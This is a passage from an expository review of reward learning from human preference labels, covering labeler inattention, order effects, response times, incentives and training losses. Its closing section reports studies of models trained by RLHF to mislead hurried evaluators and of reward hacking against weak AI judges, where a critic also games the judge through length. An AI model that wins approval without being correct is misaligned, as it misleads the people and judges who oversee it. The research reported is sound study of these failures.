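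Sometimes the second condition removes the ambiguity completely. In another of their examples, an agent installs Python and may then install an add-on called NumPy. The log looks the same whether the agent stopped after Python or then installed NumPy silently, but it does show a failed NumPy installation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that labels show that doing nothing is worth 0, a failed NumPy installation alone is worth −5, and installing Python and then failing with NumPy is worth −4. The failure lowers the value by 5, so installing Python and stopping must be worth 1. If labelers value the ambiguous log at 3.5 and think it equally likely that NumPy is there or not, then having both must be worth 6, because the average of 1 and 6 is 3.5.

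The developer needs to know labelers' beliefs for this calculation. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the model of those beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. However, their upper bound on the error in the inferred values grows as the beliefs come closer to creating an ambiguity, much as dividing by a small β magnified a mistake about the default.

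*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the analysis to people who can see everything but can't judge it, such as someone reading a proof they don't understand. It describes an early experiment in which evaluators approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. A developer who knows what the evaluators believed can interpret their approval as approval of grasping.

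Lang and Forré treat an output's value as a sum over its features, each with a fixed weight. Labelers apply the right weights to the features they believe the output has. Without prior restrictions on the weights, the feedback identifies the true value of every output exactly when each output's real features are a weighted sum of the features labelers believe various outputs have. For instance, labelers may miss a wrong dose in a table but notice one in an answer's first line. The developer can infer from their judgments of the visible errors how much a wrong dose matters to them, and apply the same penalty to the hidden ones. If labelers never notice a wrong dose anywhere, the developer can't learn the penalty from their feedback.

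This is the most promising way to learn about hidden flaws from ordinary labels, but it is demanding, because the developer has to know which answers contain the wrong dose and what labelers believed about them. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model of beliefs can be enough if it can represent everything the true model could and still leaves no ambiguity. How to build one in practice is an open problem, though they suggest using the internal features of large AI models.

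### Assumptions that restore identification

The impossibility results apply to developers who assume almost nothing, but real developers always make some assumptions. The table shows what unlimited labels would identify under each of several assumptions, and which labels would be evidence against it.

| Assumption | What labels then identify | Labels that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal attention to every pair, no defaults | All differences in R*, up to a common scale | Log odds that don't sum to zero around a cycle |
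| Equal attention to every pair, a fixed bonus for each output | R* and the bonus combined, but not separately | The same |
| No defaults, attention varies | Which output is better, unless labelers split evenly | Majorities that form a cycle |
| Defaults no larger than b, attention varies | Which output is better, if the log odds exceed b | A cycle in which all the log odds exceed b |
| A known model of labelers' beliefs that leaves no ambiguity | The value of every outcome, up to an added constant | Choices that no values could produce under the model |

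Developers can also let attention vary in limited ways. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes earlier methods in which β depends on the type of feedback, the labeler's expertise or the individual labeler. These methods reduce the number of unknowns because many comparisons share one β. They don't allow for an expert who checks the dose in one answer but misses it in another, and this kind of variation causes the most trouble here. A developer with enough labels from one person could look for signs of this variation by checking whether that person's log odds sum to zero around cycles of comparisons.

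Nonzero sums could come from uneven attention or defaults specific to particular pairs, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which. Even if the sums are zero, a steady bonus for each output may be distorting the scores.

Suppose two developers fit reward models to the same labels and find that an extra hundred words raises an answer's score by 0.3. One thinks labelers value the added detail and leaves the scores alone. The other thinks labelers mistake length for quality and subtracts 0.3 per hundred words to estimate deliberative reward. If the second developer adds that 0.3 per hundred words back as a default when predicting choices, the two models predict every label equally well, including labels not yet collected. To settle the disagreement, the developers would have to find out what labelers noticed in the longer answers or would choose after checking them properly.

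## What extra measurements can add

If a developer can't tell from labels whether people value long answers or mistake length for quality, they can collect other data. They can show labelers the same pair of answers in different ways, time them, track where they look, pay them for correct choices, or point out facts they may have missed. Each kind of data rules out some of the explanations that fit the labels, but only if the developer also assumes something about how people choose.

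### Changing the order of the answers

The easiest approach is to vary an ancillary condition, such as which answer comes first. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how much this can reveal about preferences even if each person chooses only once.

Suppose a developer shows answer A first to a random half of the labelers and second to the rest. 80% choose A when it comes first, and 40% when it comes second. Assume that coming first never makes an answer less attractive to anyone. Then the 40% who choose A from second place would also choose it from first place. By the same reasoning, the 20% who choose B when A comes first would choose B in either order. So 60% of labelers choose consistently, and two-thirds of those prefer A. The remaining 40% pick whichever answer comes first. If f is the share choosing A when it is first and s is the share choosing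 A when it is second, then

share of consistent choosers who prefer A = s / (s + 1 − f)

If some labelers favor whatever comes second, the method wrongly adds equal numbers of them to the two consistent groups. This pulls the estimate toward 50%, so the true share in this example would be at least two-thirds.

The method also assumes that people who would choose the same answer in both orders really prefer it. This is weaker than the usual assumption that every choice reflects a preference. But the method, like P*, can't detect a flaw that labelers miss in both orders.

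The 40% who follow the order could prefer either answer, so the share of all labelers who prefer A could be anywhere from 40% (if they all prefer B) to 80% (if they all prefer A). If we don't assume that order pushes everyone the same way, the range widens to 20–100%.

It is risky to assume that the consistent labelers prefer the same answers as the rest. If A is accurate but technical and B is plainer, labelers with medical training may choose A in either order, while those without training choose whichever answer the order favors but would prefer B if they thought about it. People may also resist the effect of order only when they care a lot about the choice. If A's supporters feel strongly and B's only mildly, A's supporters will then be overrepresented among the consistent labelers.

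Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American company's pension plan. Among new employees, 49.1% participated when they had to sign up, and 85.9% did when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. So 63.2% would make the same choice under either default, and 77.7% of those preferred to enroll. Estimating the share of all employees who preferred to enroll requires further assumptions.

| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to enroll |
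|---|---|
| The default may push some people the opposite way | 35% to 100% |
| The default only pulls people toward itself | 49% to 86% |
| Also, consistent employees want to enroll at least as often as the rest | 49% to 78% |
| Also, employees of the same pay, age, sex and race have the same preferences on average, consistent or not | 75% |
| Instead, within those groups, employees override the default only when enough is at stake | 69% |

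Groups with more consistent employees also had more employees who preferred to enroll, so 77.7% is probably too high for the whole workforce. Most employees seem likely to prefer enrolling, but the size of that majority depends heavily on which assumption we accept.

Goldin and Reck also suggest varying something that affects how susceptible people are to the order, such as the time limit. Suppose that with more time, 75% of labelers choose A when it is first and 45% when it is second. Then 70% are consistent, up ten points, and the newly consistent labelers split evenly between A and B. So labelers who needed more time to resist the order are less likely to prefer A than those who resisted it from the start, which is a reason to doubt that two-thirds of the whole pool prefer A.

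This calculation assumes that extra time doesn't change which answer labelers prefer. The data can show when the method's assumptions fail. If they all held, everyone who chose A from second place in a hurry would still choose it with more time. If the share choosing A from second place fell from 40% to 30% with more time, some apparently consistent labelers must have changed their minds, perhaps because they found a flaw in A.

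### What response times reveal

People usually take longer to choose between options that are close. Xing measured how informative decision time is, using data from an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars. Their task was to pick the bar closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap between the options was a known whole number from −3 to 3. Average decision time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps.

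A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the gap, including its direction, but only 0.0001 bits about its size. Large gaps favored each side equally often, so the design largely guaranteed that the chosen bar would reveal almost nothing about the gap's size. The decision time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is 350 times as much but still very little, since specifying one of four sizes can take up to two bits. Knowing the true gaps also let Xing measure how strongly each person's choices responded to them, and the most responsive person was six times as responsive as the least.

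To get from times to rewards, researchers usually use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person accumulates noisy evidence, which favors A at an average rate v (the drift), and chooses when the total reaches a threshold, b for A or −b for B. Then

P(A chosen) = σ(2bv) and average time = b · tanh(bv) / v

The choice probabilities are those of the Bradley–Terry model, and they depend only on the product bv. A careful labeler with b = 1 and v = 0.5 chooses A 73% of the time, and so does a hasty one with b = 0.5 and v = 1. But the careful labeler takes four times as long on average (0.92 units of time against 0.23). If we count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(bv), and so

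average choice / average time = v / b

The choices give us bv and this ratio gives us v/b, so together they determine both v and b.

In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use this relationship to train reward models. When people choose the same answer almost every time, more labels add little, but decisions keep getting faster as the gap between the two answers' rewards grows. They prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error from labels alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error with response times grows much more slowly. They tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

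Response times could also help when labelers disagree. Suppose nine in ten labelers slightly prefer A, with a drift of 0.25 toward A, and one in ten strongly prefers B, with a drift of 3 toward B. With a threshold of 1, about 56% choose A, although the average drift favors B. The labelers who prefer B decide about three times as fast, which shows that their preference is stronger. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and times together identify the average drift even if each anonymous labeler chooses only once, provided they all share one threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that a model can't always adapt to a new person's rewards from labels alone, but can if it also has their response times and the drift-diffusion model holds.

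On 13,793 real choices between money now and $10 later, the method of Echenique and colleagues came closer to people's average preferences than choices alone. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.998 and choices alone scored about 0.994, so choices alone were already close. The method relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same threshold. If some people are quicker to decide by temperament, it treats their speed as a sign of strong preferences and gives them too much weight.

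Reading speed and the difficulty of the text also affect response times. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) therefore compare times only within groups of similar decisions, such as those made by one labeler, and use only the order of the times. In simulations, this method matched a standard reward model with 61% to 83% as much data.

Hidden flaws are a harder problem, because the drift reflects only evidence the labeler notices. In the earlier examples of the similar summaries and the rarely checked dose, choices split 55% to 45%. With a threshold of 1, the drift is 0.1 in both cases, so the model predicts the same choices and response times. Xing suggests that response times could separate near-ties from large differences that labelers fail to detect. That may work if labelers are hasty, but nothing relevant was hidden in the experiment with the bars. If a dangerous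 answer is also fluent and long, labelers may choose it quickly, and a reward model that uses response times would then score it even higher.

### Where labelers look

Eye and mouse tracking can give more direct evidence of what a labeler missed. If the dosage table was at the bottom of an answer and the labeler never scrolled that far, they can't have checked it. But a labeler can also look straight at a number without realizing it is wrong.

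In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded webcam gaze and mouse movements while people questioned chatbots and compared their answers. A model that used only the text correctly predicted the preferred answer 55% of the time, and adding the tracking data raised this to 64%. Some people barely read the answers. Attention also varied with layout. People concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but on the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines in the left-hand one.

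Gaze data can improve predictions of people's choices without helping to correct their mistakes. If people linger over the answer they are about to pick, gaze helps predict the pick whether or not it is a mistake. In Xing's data, looking at a bar for an extra second was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step improvement in the bar's angle. But Xing notes that people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning toward it.

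Skipping text isn't always a mistake. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which introduces a dataset of mouse movements from people comparing AI answers, points out that when an answer is far too wordy, someone may reasonably decide after reading a small part of it. Tracking data are therefore most useful when the developer already knows where an important flaw is and wants to know whether the labeler could have seen it.

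### Paying for accuracy

If labelers skip checks because checking takes effort, a developer can find out how much effort by varying the reward for a correct choice. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, borrow the method from the theory of the firm, in which economists work out a company's costs from how much it produces at each price. Here the price is the bonus π for a correct choice, and the output is the labeler's accuracy q. The labeler chooses the accuracy that maximizes πq − K(q), where K is the cost of attention. At the best choice, the cost of a little more accuracy equals the bonus, so K′(q) = π. Adding up these marginal costs gives

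K = π · q(π) − (area under the accuracy curve from 0 to π)

Suppose labelers are right 60% of the time with no bonus, and their accuracy rises steadily to 80% as the bonus for a correct answer rises to $1. At $1 they earn an average of 80 cents per comparison. The area under the curve is 70 cents, which is what they gain after subtracting the cost of the extra attention, so that attention costs them the equivalent of 10 cents.

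A developer who tries only a few bonuses can still find a range for the cost. With data only for bonuses of zero and $1, the cost lies between 0 and 20 cents. If the developer also finds that accuracy is 70% at a 50-cent bonus, the range narrows to between 5 and 15 cents.

Caplin and his co-authors tested the method by asking people whether a screen of 24 shapes contained more seven-sided or nine-sided ones. Each correct answer raised their chance of winning $10. On the easiest version, people were right more than 70% of the time with no reward. To gain an average of 20 percentage points of winning chance per question, they needed a reward of 21.8 points per correct answer on the easiest version, where they were right 92% of the time, and 26.4 points on the hardest, where they were right 76% of the time. The estimated attention cost was equivalent to a 0.8% chance of the prize on the easiest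 version and 1.1% on the hardest. Estimated costs also increased closely in line with decision time.

These estimates leave out the roughly half of the 814 participants who finished in under five minutes. As a group, they did no better than guessing, whatever the reward, so bonuses evidently don't make everyone attentive. The theory also assumes that people know what to check. Caplin and colleagues mention seaweed farmers in Indonesia who never noticed that the size of their pods affected the harvest. Similarly, a larger bonus may not help if it never occurs to a labeler to check the dosage table.

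The developer needs comparisons with known correct answers, such as pairs with a planted error. The results show what careful labeling costs, which helps the developer set the labeling budget. But they don't show how much an error matters, because a $1 bonus is worth the same to a labeler whether they earn it by catching a fatal dose or a spelling mistake.

### Telling labelers what they may have missed

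Giving labelers the relevant facts informs them, but it also draws their attention to whatever those facts describe. Letting them choose again may therefore not show what they would judge best, even though it seems the most direct way to find out. *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025) tested for this effect using choices whose value was known in advance. One option paid out three kinds of coins and three colored boxes, each worth a set amount of money. The other paid a sum of money plus a lottery ticket.

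Most participants knew what every coin and box was worth, and all had confirmed they understood that any reminders would be random. Even so, a reminder about one feature, such as "12 pennies add $0.12", raised their response to it by 69% on average. Their response to each other feature fell by about 10%, and together these losses offset three-quarters of the gain.

Participants thought they had a 27% chance of winning the lottery, when the true chance was about 10%. Yet telling them the true odds made them 5.1 percentage points more likely to choose the option with the lottery, because it reminded them that there was a lottery. Similarly, labelers might like an answer more after being told that its safety warning is less useful than they thought.

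A common remedy is to give everyone information about the same feature and vary only what it says, so that attention stays the same. Conlon shows that this gets the direction of a preference right but can badly distort its size. In Conlon's experiments, coins and boxes were equally valuable, but boxes appeared to be worth 31% as much as coins when the information was about a coin, and 147% as much when it was about a box. Conlon instead runs one such experiment for each feature, measures how people respond to the feature the information describes, and compares those responses. This came within 11% of the true relative value.

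In labeling, for example, suppose that with full attention a wrong dose would lower an answer's log odds of being chosen by 4, and an invented citation would lower them by 2. Labelers normally give doses 10% of full attention and citations 50%, and a note about either raises attention to it to 90%. For simplicity, the example assumes that neither feature distracts labelers from the other.

| Notes that labelers see | Effect of a wrong dose | Effect of an invented citation | Apparent importance of dose relative to citation |
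|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| About citations only | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| About doses only | 3.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Separate experiments, each effect measured with its own note | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

Only the separate experiments recover the true ratio of 2. They do so because the two notes raise attention to the same level. Conlon could check this assumption because the experiment fixed the value of every feature. A developer could check it on planted errors with agreed penalties, but would have to assume it also holds for ordinary answers.

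### Do better interfaces reveal preferences or create them?

Developers can also redesign the labeling task so that people choose in the way developers assume when they train the reward model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with clips from a driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Someone comparing two clips might prefer the one with more points, or the one in which the vehicle made better decisions. If labelers judge decisions but developers train the reward model as if labelers count points, the model may learn the wrong rewards.

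In experiments, showing people the relevant score and training them to use a particular standard both made them follow the intended standard closely, while rewording the question worked only in some cases. Developers couldn't show scores in practice because that requires already knowing the rewards. Training was less reliable when people had to apply it to a new task, possibly because it tired them.

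Such interfaces may instill the preferences they are meant to reveal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. That is plausible in a game whose rules fix what a coin is worth, but less clear for comments on the novelist's draft, where nothing fixes how much warmth should count against severity. If a developer trains labelers to favor severe comments, their labels will agree more often and the reward model will fit them better. That better fit would not show whether the training clarified the labelers' views or replaced them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compare labels to survey answers, and cite research in which people who knew they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

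The objection is weak when the target is a written criterion that the developer openly defends. The training is then meant to teach labelers to apply that criterion, much as umpires should learn the strike zone in the rulebook. But the developer can't also present the resulting labels as evidence of what users independently want.

If the target is people's own considered judgment, the developer could randomly assign labelers to interfaces that emphasize different things. For the novelist's draft, the developer might ask one group to look first for weaknesses in the writing and the other to look first at how the comments would make the novelist feel. Both groups would see the same replies and facts. If they still disagree after reading everything, the interface is probably partly determining how much weight they give each consideration. For the medical answer, one interface might start with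 the dosage table and the other with the list of side effects. If both groups reject the dangerous dose once they have checked it, the developer has much better reason to think the interface helped them see a problem they already cared about.

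## What each target means for the training objective

A developer has to turn labels into a loss, a quantity that training can minimize. The four targets that rely on labels lead to different losses. In this section, d stands for r(chosen) − r(rejected).

| Target | Loss, added up over the data |
|---|---|
| The choices people make | −log σ(d) |
| Only what choices agree on (P*) | max(0, m − [r(x) − r(y)]) for each pair with x P* y, and nothing for other pairs |
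| A preference inferred by modeling attention | −log of the average of σ(η + βd) over plausible values of β and η |
| A considered judgment | −w · log σ(d), with a larger weight w for better-informed labels |

The loss for actual choices is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The P* loss pushes x's score above y's until the gap reaches m, which the developer has to choose because P* gives only the order of the outputs, not the size of the gap. When choices conflict, the P* loss doesn't require a gap, but the reward model still scores both outputs, and any gap between their scores depends on what it learned from other pairs. A developer could keep that gap from influencing the chatbot by skipping the reward model and training the chatbot directly on the ranked pairs.

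In the attention loss, η is positive when the default favors the chosen output. If labels for the same pair share β and η, the developer averages their joint probability.

### Four losses on the same three outputs

In the earlier example, outputs A, B and C have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and labelers notice some differences much more easily than others. With ε = 0.4, 60% of labelers choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 88% choose B over C.

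| Objective | Further assumption or data | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Predict choices with scores | None | B |
| Predict choices without scores, then use Nash learning | None | A |
| P* | People choose the worse output never, or at most 5% of the time | Undecided |
| P* | People choose the worse output at most 15% of the time | Undecided, but B above C |
| Model attention | Same β for every pair, no defaults | B |
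| Model attention | β varies, no defaults | A |
| Model attention | β varies, defaults of at most 0.5 | Undecided, but B above C |
| Model attention | β varies, any defaults | Undecided |
| Considered judgment | No informed labels | Undecided |
| Considered judgment | Informed labels carry more than 12% of the weight | A |

Bradley–Terry ranks B first because B beats C so easily. P* would need a threshold above 40% to rank A over anything, which would mean ignoring two labelers in five. Modeling attention puts A first only if the developer assumes defaults are absent or very small, since Xing shows that unrestricted defaults allow any ranking.

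The considered-judgment loss needs labels from people who saw everything that mattered. Given the true gaps between the outputs, these labelers would choose A over B 73% of the time, A over C 88% and B over C 73%. When the developer samples all three pairs equally, Bradley–Terry ranks outputs by their total wins. In 100 hurried comparisons of each pair, B wins 128 times and A 120, but in 100 informed comparisons of each pair, A would win 161 times and B 100. When the two kinds of labels are combined, A moves ahead of B once the informed labels make up about 12% of the total weight. If only 1% of the labels are informed, each must count as much as about 14 hurried ones.

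The size of the gap matters as well as the order. For one prompt, the developer chooses the probabilities π(y) to maximize the average reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the starting model, π₀. The probabilities must add up to one, so at the best solution r(y) − τ log[π(y)/π₀(y)] is the same for every answer, and therefore

π(A)/π(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] · e^([r(A) − r(B)]/τ)

Suppose τ is 0.1 and the starting model gives A and B equally often. Bradley–Terry's gap of about 0.12 in favor of B makes the trained model give B more than three times as often as A. With the true gap of 1 in favor of A, it would give A about 22,000 times as often as B.

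### When several rewards fit the labels

Wherever the table shows "undecided", the developer has to train the chatbot without knowing which of many rewards is right. Suppose only two rewards remain possible.

| Possibility | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| A is sound | 4 | 1 |
| A has a hidden flaw | −1 | 1 |

One option is to average the rewards over the possibilities. At even odds, A averages 1.5 and B averages 1, so the developer trains toward A. Maximizing the average reward takes no more computation than maximizing a single one. But B has the higher average if the chance of a flaw is above 60%, and the developer can't use the labels to correct a bad guess about that chance. The result also depends on how the rewards in each row are scaled. If those in the second row were twice as large, B would have the higher average at even odds, and labels alone don't determine that scale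 when attention varies.

A cautious developer could instead choose the option with the highest worst-case reward. That is B, whose lowest possible reward is 1, compared with −1 for A. However, comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so we can add 10 to both rewards in the second row without changing any prediction. The lowest possible reward is then 4 for A and 1 for B, so the developer would choose A.

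To avoid this, the developer can measure each reward relative to the starting model's average. Moving toward A would then lose value if A has the flaw, and moving toward B would lose value if A is sound, so the most cautious policy is to leave the model unchanged. That protects users from a bad update but preserves any mistakes the starting model makes.

Another solution is to minimize the largest possible regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy under the true reward. Always giving A risks a regret of 2, and always giving B risks 3. Giving A 60% of the time limits the regret to 1.2 in either case. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) applies this rule when the data identify only a range for the chance that an action benefits someone. It shows that the worst-case regret can be computed from the data even though the actual regret can't. For a chatbot,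 though, the 60–40 mix gives some users the worse answer whichever reward is true, which is hard to defend if the flaw is a dangerous dose.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a method that fits a reward model as usual, fine-tunes it to be pessimistic, and then trains the policy on it without a KL penalty. The resulting policy provably performs about as well as any policy in a certain class that the dataset covers well. Pessimism helps when some kinds of answer have too few labels, but much less when an answer has a hidden flaw, because a dataset can cover a dangerous answer thoroughly with labels that still favor it.

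The developer can also leave the pair out of training and ask for more information. If A is as likely to have the flaw as not, a check that reveals whether it does raises the expected reward from 1.5 to 2.5, because the developer can then pick the better answer. That gain recurs every time the chatbot answers a similar question, so one check can be worth its price. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human labels took between ten seconds and five minutes each and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

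*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) studies how to spend a limited budget on new comparisons when a developer already has a dataset, and finds that using the old data consistently improves the final policy. But the new comparisons have to be informative. In *Skywork*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data barely improved the reward model, whereas adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Collecting more answers about A from hurried labelers would similarly add little.

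### Estimating who paid attention

A developer can only use the attention loss after deciding how attention varies. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, assume that it varies between users. They consider the comparisons that ChatGPT users make between two replies, and propose generating the replies with two models, one stronger than the other. If μ is the share of fully attentive choices that favor the stronger model, and a is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

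chance of picking the stronger model's reply = 1/2 + a(μ − 1/2)

A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive (a = 1, μ = 0.6) or mostly guessing (a = 0.2, μ = 1). To distinguish these cases, Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate μ. An algorithm then alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and updating the overall distribution, and the developer drops the least attentive users.

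Filtering was tested on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. Dropping the bottom 20% raised the trained model's win rate over the starting model by one to six percentage points. When both replies came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering didn't help, because attentive users and guessers then behave alike. A reward model stood in for the fully attentive user, so the test assumes that the target is the preference behind inattentive choices.

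With real users, the method could confuse taste with inattention. A careful reader who chose the weaker model's replies half the time because they were shorter would appear to be guessing. If the stronger model also wrote longer replies, someone who always picked the longer reply would appear extremely attentive.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each labeler's reliability together with a "latent true preference" that it assumes exists for each comparison. It does this mainly by looking at how different labelers' answers to the same comparison relate. This works well when labelers make independent mistakes, but if most of them favor longer responses, the few who don't will seem unreliable. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related concern that changes in labelers' state during a session may distort labels in ways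 that persist in the reward model.

### Which labels deserve more weight?

Developers can easily record labeling time, but the evidence is mixed on whether the considered-judgment loss should give slower labels more weight. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected suggestions that contained planted errors. They spent 55 seconds on average whether they got an item right or wrong. Longer total working time was associated with greater accuracy, but also with more unnecessary corrections. People fixed 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the labeling rules.

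A slow label can also mean that the choice was close. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among labelers to approximate preference strength, and its correlation with response time was only −0.08 for a typical labeler. Weighting labels by what people knew when they chose makes more sense than weighting them by response time.

*RLHS* (2025) offers one way to inform labelers, which it calls hindsight simulation. Before rating a chatbot's advice, a labeler sees a simulation of what happens when someone follows it. A shopper might be delighted with a recommendation until the simulation shows that the product lacks a feature they need. The method measures success by satisfaction with the outcome, which is closer to a considered judgment than to an immediate choice. But the simulation has to be realistic, or it will misinform labelers.

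### Adjusting each label for likely bias

Horter and colleagues, in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let a language model judge how much to trust each label. The judge estimates D, the probability that the answer the labeler chose reflects a known cognitive bias. The method then replaces the usual fixed β with

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ sets how much suspicion it takes to discount a label and k sets how sharply the discount rises. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

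Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke biases, such as whether a politically active woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second, although it can't be more likely. For each question, the researchers simulated three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. With a fixed β of 1, the best-fitting reward gap is log 3, or 1.1, in favor of the biased answer. With the values of β above, the gap is about 3.6 in favor of the correct answer.

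On the larger of two datasets, the model trained this way answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before any of this training and about 1.7% for models trained with a fixed β. These differences depend on how well the judge recognizes each type of bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four types where it was close to guessing.

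This method does more than model attention. In Xing's model, each pair of answers has one β, so a low β weakens a three-to-one majority but can't reverse it. Here β depends on which answer the labeler chose, so a confident judge can reverse the majority. This is useful when the judge is better at recognizing mistakes than labelers are at avoiding them. But if the judge can already identify the right answer, it is less clear what the human labels add.

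The success measure is agreement with a known correct answer, which assumes that the target is considered judgment. If the target were the choices people make, the models with a fixed β would count as successful, because they learned to give the answer most labels favored. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long documented irrationality. The course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* take a similar position. The default is to respect people's preferences, but designers may override ones formed under poor conditions, such as fatigue, if they explain why and let people appeal.

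### What labelers should believe about the system

Labelers may also choose badly because they misjudge what the AI system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. But if labelers prefer it because they overestimate the car's ability, training may teach the car to take a road it can't handle.

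They argue that labelers ought to hold whatever beliefs lead to the best-performing system after training. Under simplifying assumptions, including labels without noise, they prove that if a labeler misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, is how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. A bad action costs at most δ each time the system takes it, and even if that happens at every step, the discounted total is δ(1 + γ + γ² + …), which equals the bound. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10.

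Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated labels in a small grid with cliffs, where the agent made a set share of its moves at random. When half the moves were random, labelers who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 for labelers who assumed perfect control. Labelers with accurate beliefs usually did best, but when a tenth of the moves were random, those who assumed perfect control did better (3.11 against 1.47).

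In a separate study, some human participants watched a video of a self-driving car driving well and others watched one of it crashing, then both groups compared further clips. Those who saw the crash favored cautious driving more (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. To avoid manipulating labelers, Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing them a representative sample of the system's actual behavior.

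The experimenters measure success by the trained agent's return under a reward function they already know. This assumes there is a true reward to recover, but it also means treating labels as a way to train a good system. A labeler who thinks the clip of the cliff drive is better than the safe clip should still choose the safe one if the car couldn't repeat the cliff drive. Deliberative reward gives the same answer only if the intended criterion is which behavior this car should learn, so the labeling instructions should state that criterion.

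### Training against a judge who misses things

If people approve outputs without checking them properly, training can teach a model to win approval without becoming more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. RLHF raised their approval by 6 to 9 percentage points for the answers and 14 points for the programs, with little or no improvement in correctness. Evaluators also approved a larger share of the wrong outputs, up from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task.

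These hurried evaluators judged the results but didn't supply the training labels. For the stories, the reward models learned from people without time limits or from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple ones. The program experiment therefore comes closest to training on rushed judgments. The training worked if measured by approval alone, but Wen and colleagues defined correctness by the work of people without time limits, so their measure of success presupposes considered judgment.

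In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the story experiment. The reward model was never given the story, and the software cut the stories so short that the language model usually lacked the information to answer. In effect, β was zero for correctness, because the reward couldn't depend on it. After the researchers fixed these problems and switched to a newer language model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72% in the one setting they tested. They didn't repeat the human evaluations. The program experiment also had truncation problems, though milder ones. Their results greatly weaken the evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people, and suggest that much depends on giving the judge the relevant information.

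More recent work finds the same danger with AI judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems using a weaker model's approval as the reward. Approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and this happened sooner with an even weaker judge. The researchers then added a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy then fell much less as training continued.

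The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues measured success by correct final answers, so they too assume a target other than the judge's choices. They picked mathematics because it let them detect the decline. A developer training on research summaries or policy advice would see approval rise but couldn't check for a decline this way.

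A critic doesn't always help a weak judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate failed for two of five model pairings, and the judge's method of verifying claims predicted success better than its general ability did. The study measured only the accuracy of the labels, and according to the paper, training on better labels won't necessarily produce a better model.
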